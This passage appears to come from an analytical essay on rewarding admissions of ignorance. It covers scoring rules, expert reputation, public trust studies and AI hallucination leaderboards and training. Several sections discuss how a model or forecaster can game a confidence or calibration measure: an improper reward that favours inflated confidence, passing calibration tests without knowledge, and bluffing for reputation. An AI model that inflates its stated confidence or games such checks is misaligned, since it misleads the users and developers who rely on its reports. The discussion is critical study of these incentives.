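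*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) measures the share of questions a model can answer for a cautious user, who accepts only its most confident answers and tolerates errors in at most 5% of them. After RLCR training on mathematics, that share was 0.8% on mathematics tests, even though the model got 73% of the answers right. Too many of its most confident answers were wrong, and its confidence scores were too coarse to filter out the mistakes.

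Their method, CARE, pools a model's answers to many questions and ranks them by confidence. For each of several error limits, it finds the lowest confidence threshold above which the answers still meet the limit. It rewards right answers above that threshold and wrong answers below it, and adds a reward for using a wide variety of confidences. This raised the share from 0.8% to 42.4% with no loss of accuracy on mathematics. When they trained the model on HotpotQA, the share on other subjects was 23.6% with CARE, compared with 12.3% with RLCR.

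These are the largest gains reported by any of the successors discussed here, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach's main comparison doesn't include Wang and colleagues' method. A separate model that judged the answers also reached 33.6% on the mathematics tests, so much of the gain was available without CARE. CARE's reward for being on the right side of a line is also not a proper score. With the line at 50%, a model with 60% confidence in an answer maximizes that part of the reward by reporting 100%. The reported number may therefore rank answers well without being the probability that each is right. A good ranking is enough for a user who wants to filter answers, but the regulator needs an actual probability to set her limits.

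### Weather forecasters and policy analysts

Rain forecasters, the original users of the Brier score, are the standard success story among human advisers. They are well calibrated, and IARPA's superforecasters roughly matched them. Rain forecasters make many similar predictions and soon find out what happened, so they and their employers can compare the stated probabilities with a long record. They also have good physical models of the weather. Their success shows that people can learn to give reliable probabilities under these conditions, but not how much of that success is due to the score.

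Policy analysts rarely work under such conditions. In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis*, Manski (2019) complains that they routinely make exact predictions and seldom express uncertainty, although the predictions often rest on limited data and unsupported assumptions. He calls this "incredible certitude". In one form, which he calls duelling certitudes, analysts start from different assumptions and reach opposite conclusions, for example about drug policy, without admitting any doubt. An account of his work from the National Academies contrasts this with the National Weather Service, which warned as Hurricane Harvey flooded Texas in 2017 that "all impacts are unknown".

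Manski explains false certainty partly by incentives. Many policymakers and members of the public don't like facing uncertainty, so analysts give up some credibility for stronger conclusions. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, he examines possible justifications for this and concludes that false certainty has appeal in limited contexts at most.

A scoring rule would penalise analysts who claim unwarranted certainty only if someone could later observe the outcome. That is often impossible, because nobody sees what would have happened under a policy the government rejected. Different assumptions may also fit the available data equally well, so an analyst can go on claiming certainty without being proved wrong.

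Manski prefers bounds, which show how much a conclusion depends on its assumptions. An analyst might say that the chance of harm is between 40% and 80%. The Brier score can't reward such a range directly, because it is calculated from a single probability. An analyst who has to choose 60% may appear to know more than he does.

### What the number doesn't say

In the running example, a competent scientist with an unanswerable question and an incompetent one with any question will both honestly say "60%". The regulator already believed the chance of harm was 60%, so she learns no more from this answer than from "I don't know". She also can't tell from it whether to consult a better scientist or pay for new research. Asking for probabilities improves on allowing abstention only when advisers have partial knowledge, which Backus and Little's basic model rules out.

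RLCR has the same gap. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't distinguish between an answer that nobody could know and one that the model doesn't know. Tan and colleagues raise a related problem for questions that leave out necessary information. A model could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess at the answer with near-zero confidence, and they leave open which is better.

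The regulator could also ask for the probability that a competent expert could have answered the question, and score it using an answerability check. If half of all questions are answerable, an incompetent scientist can expect to lose 0.25 points if he honestly says "50%" and 0.50 if he pretends to be sure that nobody could know. But "50%" would reveal his incompetence at once, since competent scientists in the model always know whether a question is answerable. If he cares about his reputation, he may accept the extra expected loss of 0.25 points.

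### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

The adviser who always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated because he knows what share of chemicals are harmful, but calibration doesn't require even that knowledge. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) imagine a forecaster playing against an opponent who chooses the weather to make him look bad. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can make it rain whenever he gives rain less than a 50% chance and keep the day dry otherwise. But if he chooses his forecasts partly at random, he can bring the stated and actual frequencies as close together as he likes in the long run, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

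A forecaster can become calibrated using only the record of his past forecasts and their outcomes. Suppose that it has rained more than 40% of the time after his forecasts of 40%, and less than 50% of the time after his forecasts of 50%. He can then choose between those two numbers at random, in proportions that stop either error from growing. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* extends the result by showing that a forecaster who knows in advance which calibration tests he will face can pass them all, even if the list is infinite.

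This objection is serious when advisers are judged by calibration alone, but weaker when they are judged by the Brier score. Foster and Hart (2026) explain that the average Brier penalty is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score measures how well the forecasts sort cases with different outcomes into different groups, and lower is better.

Suppose two advisers assess the same chemicals, half of which raise answerable questions. The first always says "60%". The second is competent, so he answers the answerable questions correctly and with certainty, and says "60%" to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first loses 0.24 points on average and the second only 0.12, because he loses nothing on the answerable questions. Over enough questions, the regulator can tell them apart, but she has to compare them on the same questions, since a competent adviser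 who received only unanswerable ones would also lose 0.24 on average.

### Forecasters who want to look good

The proof that an adviser does best by stating his true probability assumes that he cares only about his score. Human forecasters also care about their reputations, and the reputational models described earlier apply to stated probabilities as well as to plain answers. In the running example, saying "100%" instead of "60%" worsens the scientist's Brier score by 0.16 on average. It also raises his expected reputation by 0.40, the same gain a bluffer gets under an answer check when the regulator expects honesty.

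For him to report honestly, one Brier point must therefore be worth at least 2.5 times as much to him as the difference between being thought certainly incompetent and certainly competent. He would have to place the same minimum weight on the policy under an answer check, because the Brier score in effect rewards him for the quality of the policy. If the regulator could score only some of his reports, she would have to make the reward for each scored report proportionately larger.

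Awarding prizes for the best scores can also undermine the incentive to report honest probabilities. A forecaster who cares only about becoming one of IARPA's superforecasters may do better to exaggerate, because a run of bold forecasts that happens to come true will beat an honest record, and finishing last is no worse for him than narrowly missing the prize.

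## The case against rewarding admissions of ignorance

The schemes described so far try to make an honest "I don't know" worth more than a guess. Some economists who study how to pay advisers think it should sometimes be worth less, because they worry that advisers won't bother to find out the answer. Critics of cautious chatbots argue that a guess can be useful to someone who can check it, and that a model that can look things up would need to admit ignorance less often. Some add that users dislike chatbots that often abstain.

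### Paying advisers who did not try

Anyone can say "I don't know", whether they have spent a month on the question or never looked at it. Suppose an adviser has a 20% chance of being right without working, and can find the answer for certain by doing work he considers as bad as losing *c* points. He does the work if it raises his score by more than *c* points.

| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Best he can do without working | He works if *c* is below |
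|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Guess, for 0.20 on average | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Abstain, for 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | Abstain, for 0 | 1.00 |

The last two schemes have the same confidence threshold of 75%, so once the adviser has finished his research he makes the same choice under both. But finding the answer gains him only a quarter of a point under the scheme that credits abstaining, and a whole point under the one that penalises errors. This suggests that an easy reply to the sceptics is to penalise errors instead of crediting abstention. The penalty also gives him more reason to work than ordinary marking does, because a lazy guess no longer earns anything.

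The reply works only if the adviser has something to lose. Suppose the regulator can pay a consultant anything from 0 to 1 but can't make him pay her. To fit the penalty scheme into that range, she has to add 3 to every score and divide by 4, which turns it back into the credit scheme. Developers don't face this limit because they can give an AI model negative scores in training. Training also gives a model no reason to avoid work unless developers deduct points for something like computing time.

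If the regulator can't impose penalties, she can still offer a smaller credit. A credit of 0.21 deters a guess with a 20% chance of being right, and the adviser will still work if *c* is below 0.79. But to deter a guess with a 60% chance, she has to offer more than 0.60, and an adviser who has no idea can collect that larger credit too.

### Forbidding the safe choice

In *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay 2005), the decision-maker goes further and forbids the choice that suits an ignorant adviser. The paper opens with Harry Truman's demand for a "one-handed economist" who would not say "on the other hand". The adviser and the decision-maker want the same outcome, so the adviser has no reason to mislead. But he alone has to put in the effort to learn, so he may learn too little.

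Szalay's simplest example has two extreme actions and one in the middle. The middle one is the right choice a quarter of the time, and the safest when nobody knows which is right. If the adviser is ignorant and picks it, he and the decision-maker each lose 3 on average. If he knows the situation, neither loses anything, so he will spend up to 3 on finding out. If the decision-maker forbids the middle action, they each lose an average of 7 when he is ignorant and 1 when he is informed, so he will spend up to 6.

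| Cost of learning | With the middle action allowed | With it forbidden | Effect of the ban on their combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | He learns | He learns | Loses 2 |
| 3 to 4 | He doesn't learn | He learns | Gains up to 1 |
| 4 to 6 | He doesn't learn | He learns | Loses up to 2 |
| Above 6 | He doesn't learn | He doesn't learn | Loses 8 |

The ban leaves the two of them better off only when learning costs between 3 and 4. If the cost is above 6, the adviser stays ignorant but still has to pick an extreme. The regulator faces this danger when a scientist who knows nothing tells her "harmful".

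Szalay thinks the argument explains why judges must convict or acquit, and why competition authorities must sometimes say whether a merger would hurt consumers. He also shows that the decision-maker can cut the adviser's pay for middling recommendations instead of banning them. The best restriction is often small. In one of his numerical examples, it excludes about 4.5% of possible decisions when all situations are equally likely, and about 17% when nearly all are extreme.

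He notes that his model leaves out career concerns, which may already give advisers enough reason to learn. Backus and Little's model includes such concerns, and in it an honest admission lowers the scientist's reputation from 0.50 to 0.33. But their scientist can't become competent by working harder, so the model can't show whether rewarding admissions would reduce his effort. A regulator who needs advisers both to learn and to admit ignorance can't rely on either model alone.

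### How little an admission needs to pay

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) study proper scoring rules, which reward honest reporting, and look for the one that gives a forecaster the most reason to learn. They limit scores to a fixed range because the designer could otherwise strengthen the incentive indefinitely by multiplying every score. Under the best rule, the graph of the forecaster's expected score against his belief is a V with its lowest point at the prior, so a forecaster who has learnt nothing expects the lowest score.

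In the running example, where the prior chance of harm is 60%, one such rule awards two-thirds of a point for a correct "harmful", one point for a correct "harmless" and nothing for an error. A scientist who knows nothing averages 0.40 points with either answer. One who learns the truth averages 0.80, so he will spend up to 0.40 on learning it. If the regulator instead paid him one point minus the Brier penalty, he would average 0.76 by reporting the 60% chance without investigating and get 1 after learning the truth, so he would spend only up to 0.24.

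Under this rule, the regulator can still add a small reward for honesty. If she also offered 0.41 for "I don't know", a scientist with no information would take it, and he would still spend up to 0.39 to find out the truth. The effort argument is therefore much stronger against generous credit than against credit slightly above the value of a blind guess. But the small credit does little to restrain a scientist with weak evidence. He would say "harmful" when he was 62% sure, while the regulator, if she takes him at his word, wants him to say it only when he is more than 80% sure.

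*Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting* (Shao and Fang, 2025) models an investigation that may fail however hard the adviser works, with payments that can't be negative. If the decision-maker eventually learns the truth, her best contract pays only for a correct report. But the model doesn't let the adviser say "I don't know", so an adviser whose investigation fails has to name an answer, and the result doesn't show whether the decision-maker would gain by paying for an admission.

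Risk aversion can make a well-informed adviser sound ignorant. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. An investor pays him 100 minus 100 times the Brier penalty. If he reports 75%, he gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. If he reports 50%, he gets 75 whatever happens, and a cautious analyst may prefer that. For cautious analysts, the rule that most encourages research still needs only two sets of payments, one for reports above the prior and one for reports below it.

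The case for paying only for firm predictions weakens when research takes time, as Li and Libgober (2023) show in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*. For example, an analyst might search a company's accounts for a warning sign, and his opinion changes the longer he looks without finding one. The best scheme may then have to include middling options that pay something even if the prediction is wrong, because a compromise early in the search may be a firm prediction later. Li and Libgober also find that the reward for reporting no new information should fall over time. If it rose, the analyst could wait without searching and then claim to have searched, which they call "shirk-and-lie".

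### Guesses that are cheap to check

Fortune (2024) quotes Raza Habib, a start-up founder and former Google researcher, who wants models to act as "conjecture machines". He says they must propose strange ideas, which people can then filter, if they are to create new knowledge. For creative work, he doesn't think it is necessarily terrible if a model makes things up.

The usefulness of such guesses depends on how easily users can filter out the wrong ones. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, acting on a wrong one loses 3, and getting no answer is worth 0. If the user can't check, an answer is worth having only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. If the user can run a check that catches every error but subtracts *k* points, an answer with a chance *q* of being right is worth *q* − *k*, because the user discards the wrong ones.

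| Cost of a check | An answer is worth having if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| No check possible | 75% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 5% |

A user who blindly acts on a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average. If he checks the guess first, he gains 0.15 points on average, after subtracting 0.05 for the check. If he can keep asking and each new guess also has a 20% chance, he needs an average of five attempts, or 0.25 points' worth of checks, to get the right answer.

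This approach often works for computer code. If a model calls "read_jsonl", a function that doesn't exist in the Python library pandas, the program will fail when the user runs that line. But tests can miss subtler faults, and the user needs a very reliable check if most guesses are wrong. In the example, the gain from a guess with a 20% chance of being right disappears if the check misses just over 6% of wrong answers.

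Many other kinds of advice are slow to check. For *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduates examined more than 120 claims that language models had made about research papers. This took around ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. They still disagreed on 7.5% of the judgments about whether a source supported a claim.

The user also needs to know which answers to check. Suppose an adviser knows the answers to half of all questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The table shows the average value of his replies if the user makes the best use of them.

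| What the adviser does when he doesn't know | Check costs 0.05 | Check costs 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses without saying so | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guesses and says it is a guess | 0.575 | 0.50 |

When answers are easy to check, even a guess that isn't marked as one is better than no answer, as the critics claim. When answers are hard to check, unmarked guesses destroy most of the value of the adviser's knowledge, because the user has to check everything. Marked guesses are at least as good as abstaining either way, since the user can ignore them. So this objection counts against withholding guesses but not against admitting ignorance. Advisers still need a reason to mark their guesses. When announcing their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, which could cover a marked guess as well as a plain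 "I don't know".

### Search, tools and more computation

An adviser who can look up the answer doesn't need to admit ignorance. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered about half of the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark correctly from memory. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% right, and that about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong. Models with search can therefore answer most of the questions they used to guess at or decline, so giving them search is a better remedy than only teaching them to decline.

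Fan and colleagues built a harder test with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge finds the sources and reads them, including the full text where necessary. The table gives the percentage of claims for which the source was wrong or didn't support the claim, except in coding, where it gives the percentage of replies with an invented package, function or similar error.

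| | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average error rate and cut GPT's by more than a quarter, but it didn't help everywhere. It reduced false references much more than it reduced claims that the sources didn't support. On the research questions, GPT's rate of faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while its rate of unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A user who only checks that a cited paper exists will miss most of these errors.

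Some of this is due to the tools. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Fan and colleagues expect better search and more computation to help. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may also do better. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with the human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content.

More reasoning had mixed effects on error rates. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Claude's rate stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

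In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented works and struggled with the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a model has seen traces of an obscure work in training, so a guess has some chance of being right and the usual incentive to guess applies. They consider facts about such works "intrinsically difficult" because new ones keep appearing.

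Search can't help with questions that have no available answer, but Kalai and colleagues point out that even a weak model can recognize its limits. A small model that has learned no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to judge whether it has learned enough to answer.

Search also changes why a model admits ignorance. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions are answerable, and a model can answer half of those from memory. Of the 600 it can't answer, a third (200) are unanswerable. If search lets it answer 95% of the answerable questions, only 240 remain, and the same 200 make up 83% of them, so when this model says "I don't know", the question is usually one nobody could have answered.

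## Whether audiences and leaderboards punish admissions of ignorance

Sceptics also say that people mark down advisers who admit ignorance. If they are right, honest scoring may not last. An employer whose clients prefer confident consultants will hire confident consultants, and a developer whose model drops on a leaderboard because it abstains will train it to guess. In Backus and Little's model, the regulator thinks less of a scientist who admits ignorance, even though she reasons correctly about him. Real audiences may judge such admissions more or less harshly.

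### Ranges and vague caveats

The largest experiments concern statistics, where an expert can give a figure and admit some doubt about it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows each group's average ratings on a seven-point scale.

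| What people read | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the figure seem less certain but didn't significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the writers, while the caveat reduced both kinds of trust. An uncertain figure deserves less trust, so lower trust in the figure isn't really a punishment for honesty. Trust in the writers, shown in the last column, matters more to an expert who worries about his reputation. The caveat's effect on it was small and disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with the unemployment figure.

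Halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed to readers, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. An expert who is very unsure therefore loses little by giving a wide range, but one who knows more may get little credit for a narrower one.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source, while a vague caveat could reduce both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, adding a range to a forecast of deaths also did little damage to trust. But they cite another study in which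 giving predicted Covid deaths as a range lowered general trust in scientists.

The wording of a caveat matters too. Kerr and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that words such as "estimated" or "around" do not affect trust. Saying "We are not exactly sure" how well a flu vaccine will work can lower trust. Yet a warning that an estimate of British GDP would probably change as new information arrived did not affect trust in the source. Perhaps readers blamed the missing data rather than the statisticians. If so, they accepted an explanation that Backus and Little's regulator would doubt, because an incompetent expert would give it too.

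Stating a number can also protect an expert later. Issues in Science and Technology describes a 2005 survey in which most public health experts gave avian flu around a 10% chance of starting to spread efficiently between people within three years. The extensive press coverage didn't give this figure. Officials who seemed to imply a 70% chance could look alarmist when no pandemic followed, while an official on record at 10% had little to explain.

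These experts all gave a figure rather than saying "I don't know", and readers never found out whether the figure was right. The experiments are therefore good evidence that experts can state ranges without much penalty from readers, but much weaker evidence about how readers react when experts abstain.

### Humility and competence

Research on intellectual humility, which means recognising the limits of one's knowledge, comes closer to plain admissions of ignorance. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered studies with 2,034 people. In the first, people who saw scientists as humbler also found them more trustworthy. In later studies, readers trusted a scientist described as high in humility more than one described as low in it. The scientist's gender and race made no difference, according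 to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024).

Neuroscience News' *Public Trust in Scientists Grows with Intellectual Humility* explains that the measure of trustworthiness covered expertise as well as benevolence and integrity. This counts against the sceptics, who would expect humility to make a scientist look less expert. But the humble scientist was compared with one who lacked humility, and people may dislike arrogance and still prefer an expert who answers their question to one who can't. Readers also learned about the scientist's general character, whereas a client who hears "I don't know" didn't get the answer he asked for.

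People's trust in an expert depends heavily on how competent the expert seems. In the experiment reported in *'Follow the science'*, British and American participants chose which scientists they trusted more. Describing a scientist's work as high rather than low quality raised trust from 34% to 62%, while describing him as in touch with ordinary people raised it by only 14 percentage points. An admission that makes an expert seem more honest but less competent could therefore reduce trust overall. Van der Bles and colleagues cite an older study by Johnson and Slovic in which some people thought a government agency was being honest when it admitted uncertainty, but this did not make up for their doubts about its competence.

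Audiences seem to punish admissions of ignorance partly because of what they expect from experts. In Scientific American's *How Humility Can Restore Trust in Expertise*, the organisational researchers Benjamin Walker and Lauren Keating report that most people define an expert by exceptional knowledge, and only a few mention humility. They showed each of 200 managers a short video that praised humble experts, praised confident experts or dealt with negotiation. All the managers read about a legal specialist who was open about the limits of his expertise, and those who had seen the video about humility rated him more highly as an expert than the other managers did. A similar experiment with 240 managers who had hiring experience also shifted their opinions of job candidates. Employers could apparently reduce the penalty for honesty just by telling managers to value it, although Walker and Keating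 don't yet know whether the effect lasts.

In Backus and Little's model, an expert who guesses wrong under an answer check looks no worse than one who admits ignorance. The Conversation's *Trust comes when you admit what you don't know* describes research on the same comparison with four-year-olds. Some children watched an adult say she didn't know the names of a ball, a book and a cup, while others watched an adult claim to know and get them all wrong. The children were more willing to learn afterwards from the adult who admitted ignorance. Both adults had failed easy questions, so a child who cared only about competence should have thought equally badly of both. If adults judge experts in the same way, answer checks will discourage bluffing more than the model predicts.

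Scientists may also gain trust by admitting failures. The University of Michigan's *When scientists share their failures, the public trusts them more* reports an experiment in which 1,843 American adults read simulated social media posts about research successes or failures. But a scientist who describes a failed experiment may still know a lot about the subject, so the result is limited evidence that people would trust a scientist who admits to having no answer.

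### Users of AI systems

People might react differently to a machine. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When it began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

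The hedged system gave better help, but users trusted it less, so a developer that chose between the two versions based on user trust would pick the less helpful one.

That experiment used a fictional system and is more than two years old. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, later studied explanations that models had written. Users tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges can therefore help people when they vary with the model's confidence, but not when the model attaches them to every answer.

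Users' preferences can affect a model directly if the developer trains it on human ratings. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined collections of such ratings and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models gave higher scores to replies with high stated confidence, regardless of the replies' quality.

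These two studies are the sceptics' best evidence about AI users, because they concern the data and reward models that developers use in training. However, Leng and colleagues adjusted the reward to correct for the bias, which reduced overconfidence without making the models less capable. Both studies also predate much of the shift towards verifiable-reward training, which doesn't depend on raters' preferences but usually gives a model no reward for abstaining.

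### A leaderboard that deducts points for errors

Leaderboards are a separate audience, and developers watch them closely. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and ranks them, introduced a different kind of benchmark in November of that year. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. If *c* answers are right, *p* partly right and *i* wrong, and the model abstains *a* times, its score is

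100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

This is the scheme with an error penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%, except that scores are multiplied by 100. Partly right answers get the same score as abstaining.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get fully right. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Readers can use the published figures to estimate how often each model was wrong when the benchmark appeared.

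| Model | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | −10 |

GPT-5 tied with Grok 4 for first place on accuracy but ranked below Claude 4.5 Haiku on this score, which did not punish admissions of ignorance. Haiku is a small model that answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but abstained far more often.

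The ranking could even reward abstention too much. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36, though even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions. A model can also come first by knowing more, without being especially cautious. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, thanks to accuracy 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's. It must still have answered about 40% of the questions wrongly.

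AA-Omniscience has become fairly prominent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes it among its measures of factuality, and Artificial Analysis uses it in its Intelligence Index, a composite ranking of models' overall ability. A model can still top that ranking with a poor record on hallucination. BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took first place by three points in April 2026, with a significant caveat about its AA-Omniscience result. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 57%. According to Artificial Analysis, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate at that time, at 17%.

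### The rankings in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a harder one of 3,000 questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows that, at the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

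The published figures imply roughly the following results for Carbon and Fable. The last two rows show how the same answers would have scored under other penalties.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Score with *L* = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with *L* = 0 | 59 | 68 |
| Score with *L* = 3 | 45 | 2 |

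Fable gives more right answers than Carbon, but it also gives almost two extra wrong answers for each extra right one. Carbon is therefore the better adviser if a wrong answer is more than about half as bad as a right answer is good. At the hospital's threshold of 90%, Carbon would be much better.

More caution doesn't always raise the score. Argon was wrong less often than Carbon but didn't reach the top three by score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. With a penalty of 1, it probably declined many questions that it had a better than even chance of answering correctly. A user with more to lose from errors might still prefer it.

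These results weaken the sceptics' claim that abstaining ruins a model's standing. A developer can now lead a well-known ranking with a model that abstains on about a third of the questions. In a year, the leading score has risen from 4.8 in the original paper to 54, even though the new question set, according to Artificial Analysis, lowered most models' scores. This doesn't prove that the penalty caused the improvement, since newer models also know more.

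A developer who cares about the composite ranking faces a weaker incentive. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the total, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. Each counted for 6.25% in an earlier version of the index, described in VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

Even so, 5% is enough to reverse the order of Carbon and Fable on this part of the index, which is worth 15 points. Carbon earns about 10.3 points and Fable about 8.4. If all 15 depended on accuracy, Fable would lead by 10.2 to 8.8. That changes the gap between them by more than three points, which is larger than GPT-5.5's winning margin in April.

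Using the hallucination rate in this way can lower a model's rank when it answers more questions correctly, even if it makes no more mistakes. Suppose Fable began to answer correctly the 10% of questions that it currently declines or gets only partly right, and nothing else changed. All its remaining misses would be wrong answers, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%. It would gain 1 point on the composite for accuracy but lose about 1.6 for hallucination. Its AA-Omniscience score would rise from 46 to 56, so a composite that used that score instead would avoid the problem.

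The other eight tests in the composite give no stated credit for admitting ignorance. Models taking HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, are asked how confident they are in each answer, but Artificial Analysis grades only whether the answer is right. On the coding tests, giving up scores zero, the same as submitting a program that fails. The sceptics are therefore still right about most of the composite, although one of its tests now favours caution.

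Some newer tests penalize invented facts more heavily. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that isn't part of the composite, a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. This gives a model a strong reason to leave out doubtful details that nobody asked for. But a task also fails if the work omits anything the examiners require, so a model still does better by guessing when it is unsure of a required detail.

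## Whether training teaches models to abstain selectively

A leaderboard that deducts points for errors gives developers a reason to want models that abstain, but they still need a training method that produces such models. Under such a penalty, a model's best policy is to answer the questions it is likely enough to get right and abstain on the rest. But in several recent experiments, models trained with a penalty for errors learned to answer almost everything or abstain on almost everything.

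### How abstaining spreads

GRPO, a widely used method of training with verifiable rewards, compares the scores of several replies to the same question, often eight, and makes the above-average ones more likely. Each update also changes the model's replies to other questions, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. If the model hasn't yet learnt to tell easy questions from hard ones, an update that makes it abstain on a hard question will also make it abstain on easy ones.

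Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the other half. The table shows its average score under two penalties for a wrong answer.

| What the model does | *L* = 1 | *L* = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.10 | −1.48 |
| Abstains on everything | 0 | 0 |
| Answers only the easy half | 0.40 | 0.23 |

With the higher penalty, a model that answers every question can gain 1.48 points per question by abstaining on all of them instead. Learning to answer just the easy ones would add only another 0.23. With the lower penalty, abstaining on everything scores worse than answering everything, so a model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones keeps answering.

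Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulate a model with these success rates in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. After training with a penalty of 4.5, the model answered nothing, even when it had a strong signal of which questions were easy and the best policy would have been to answer 47% of the questions.

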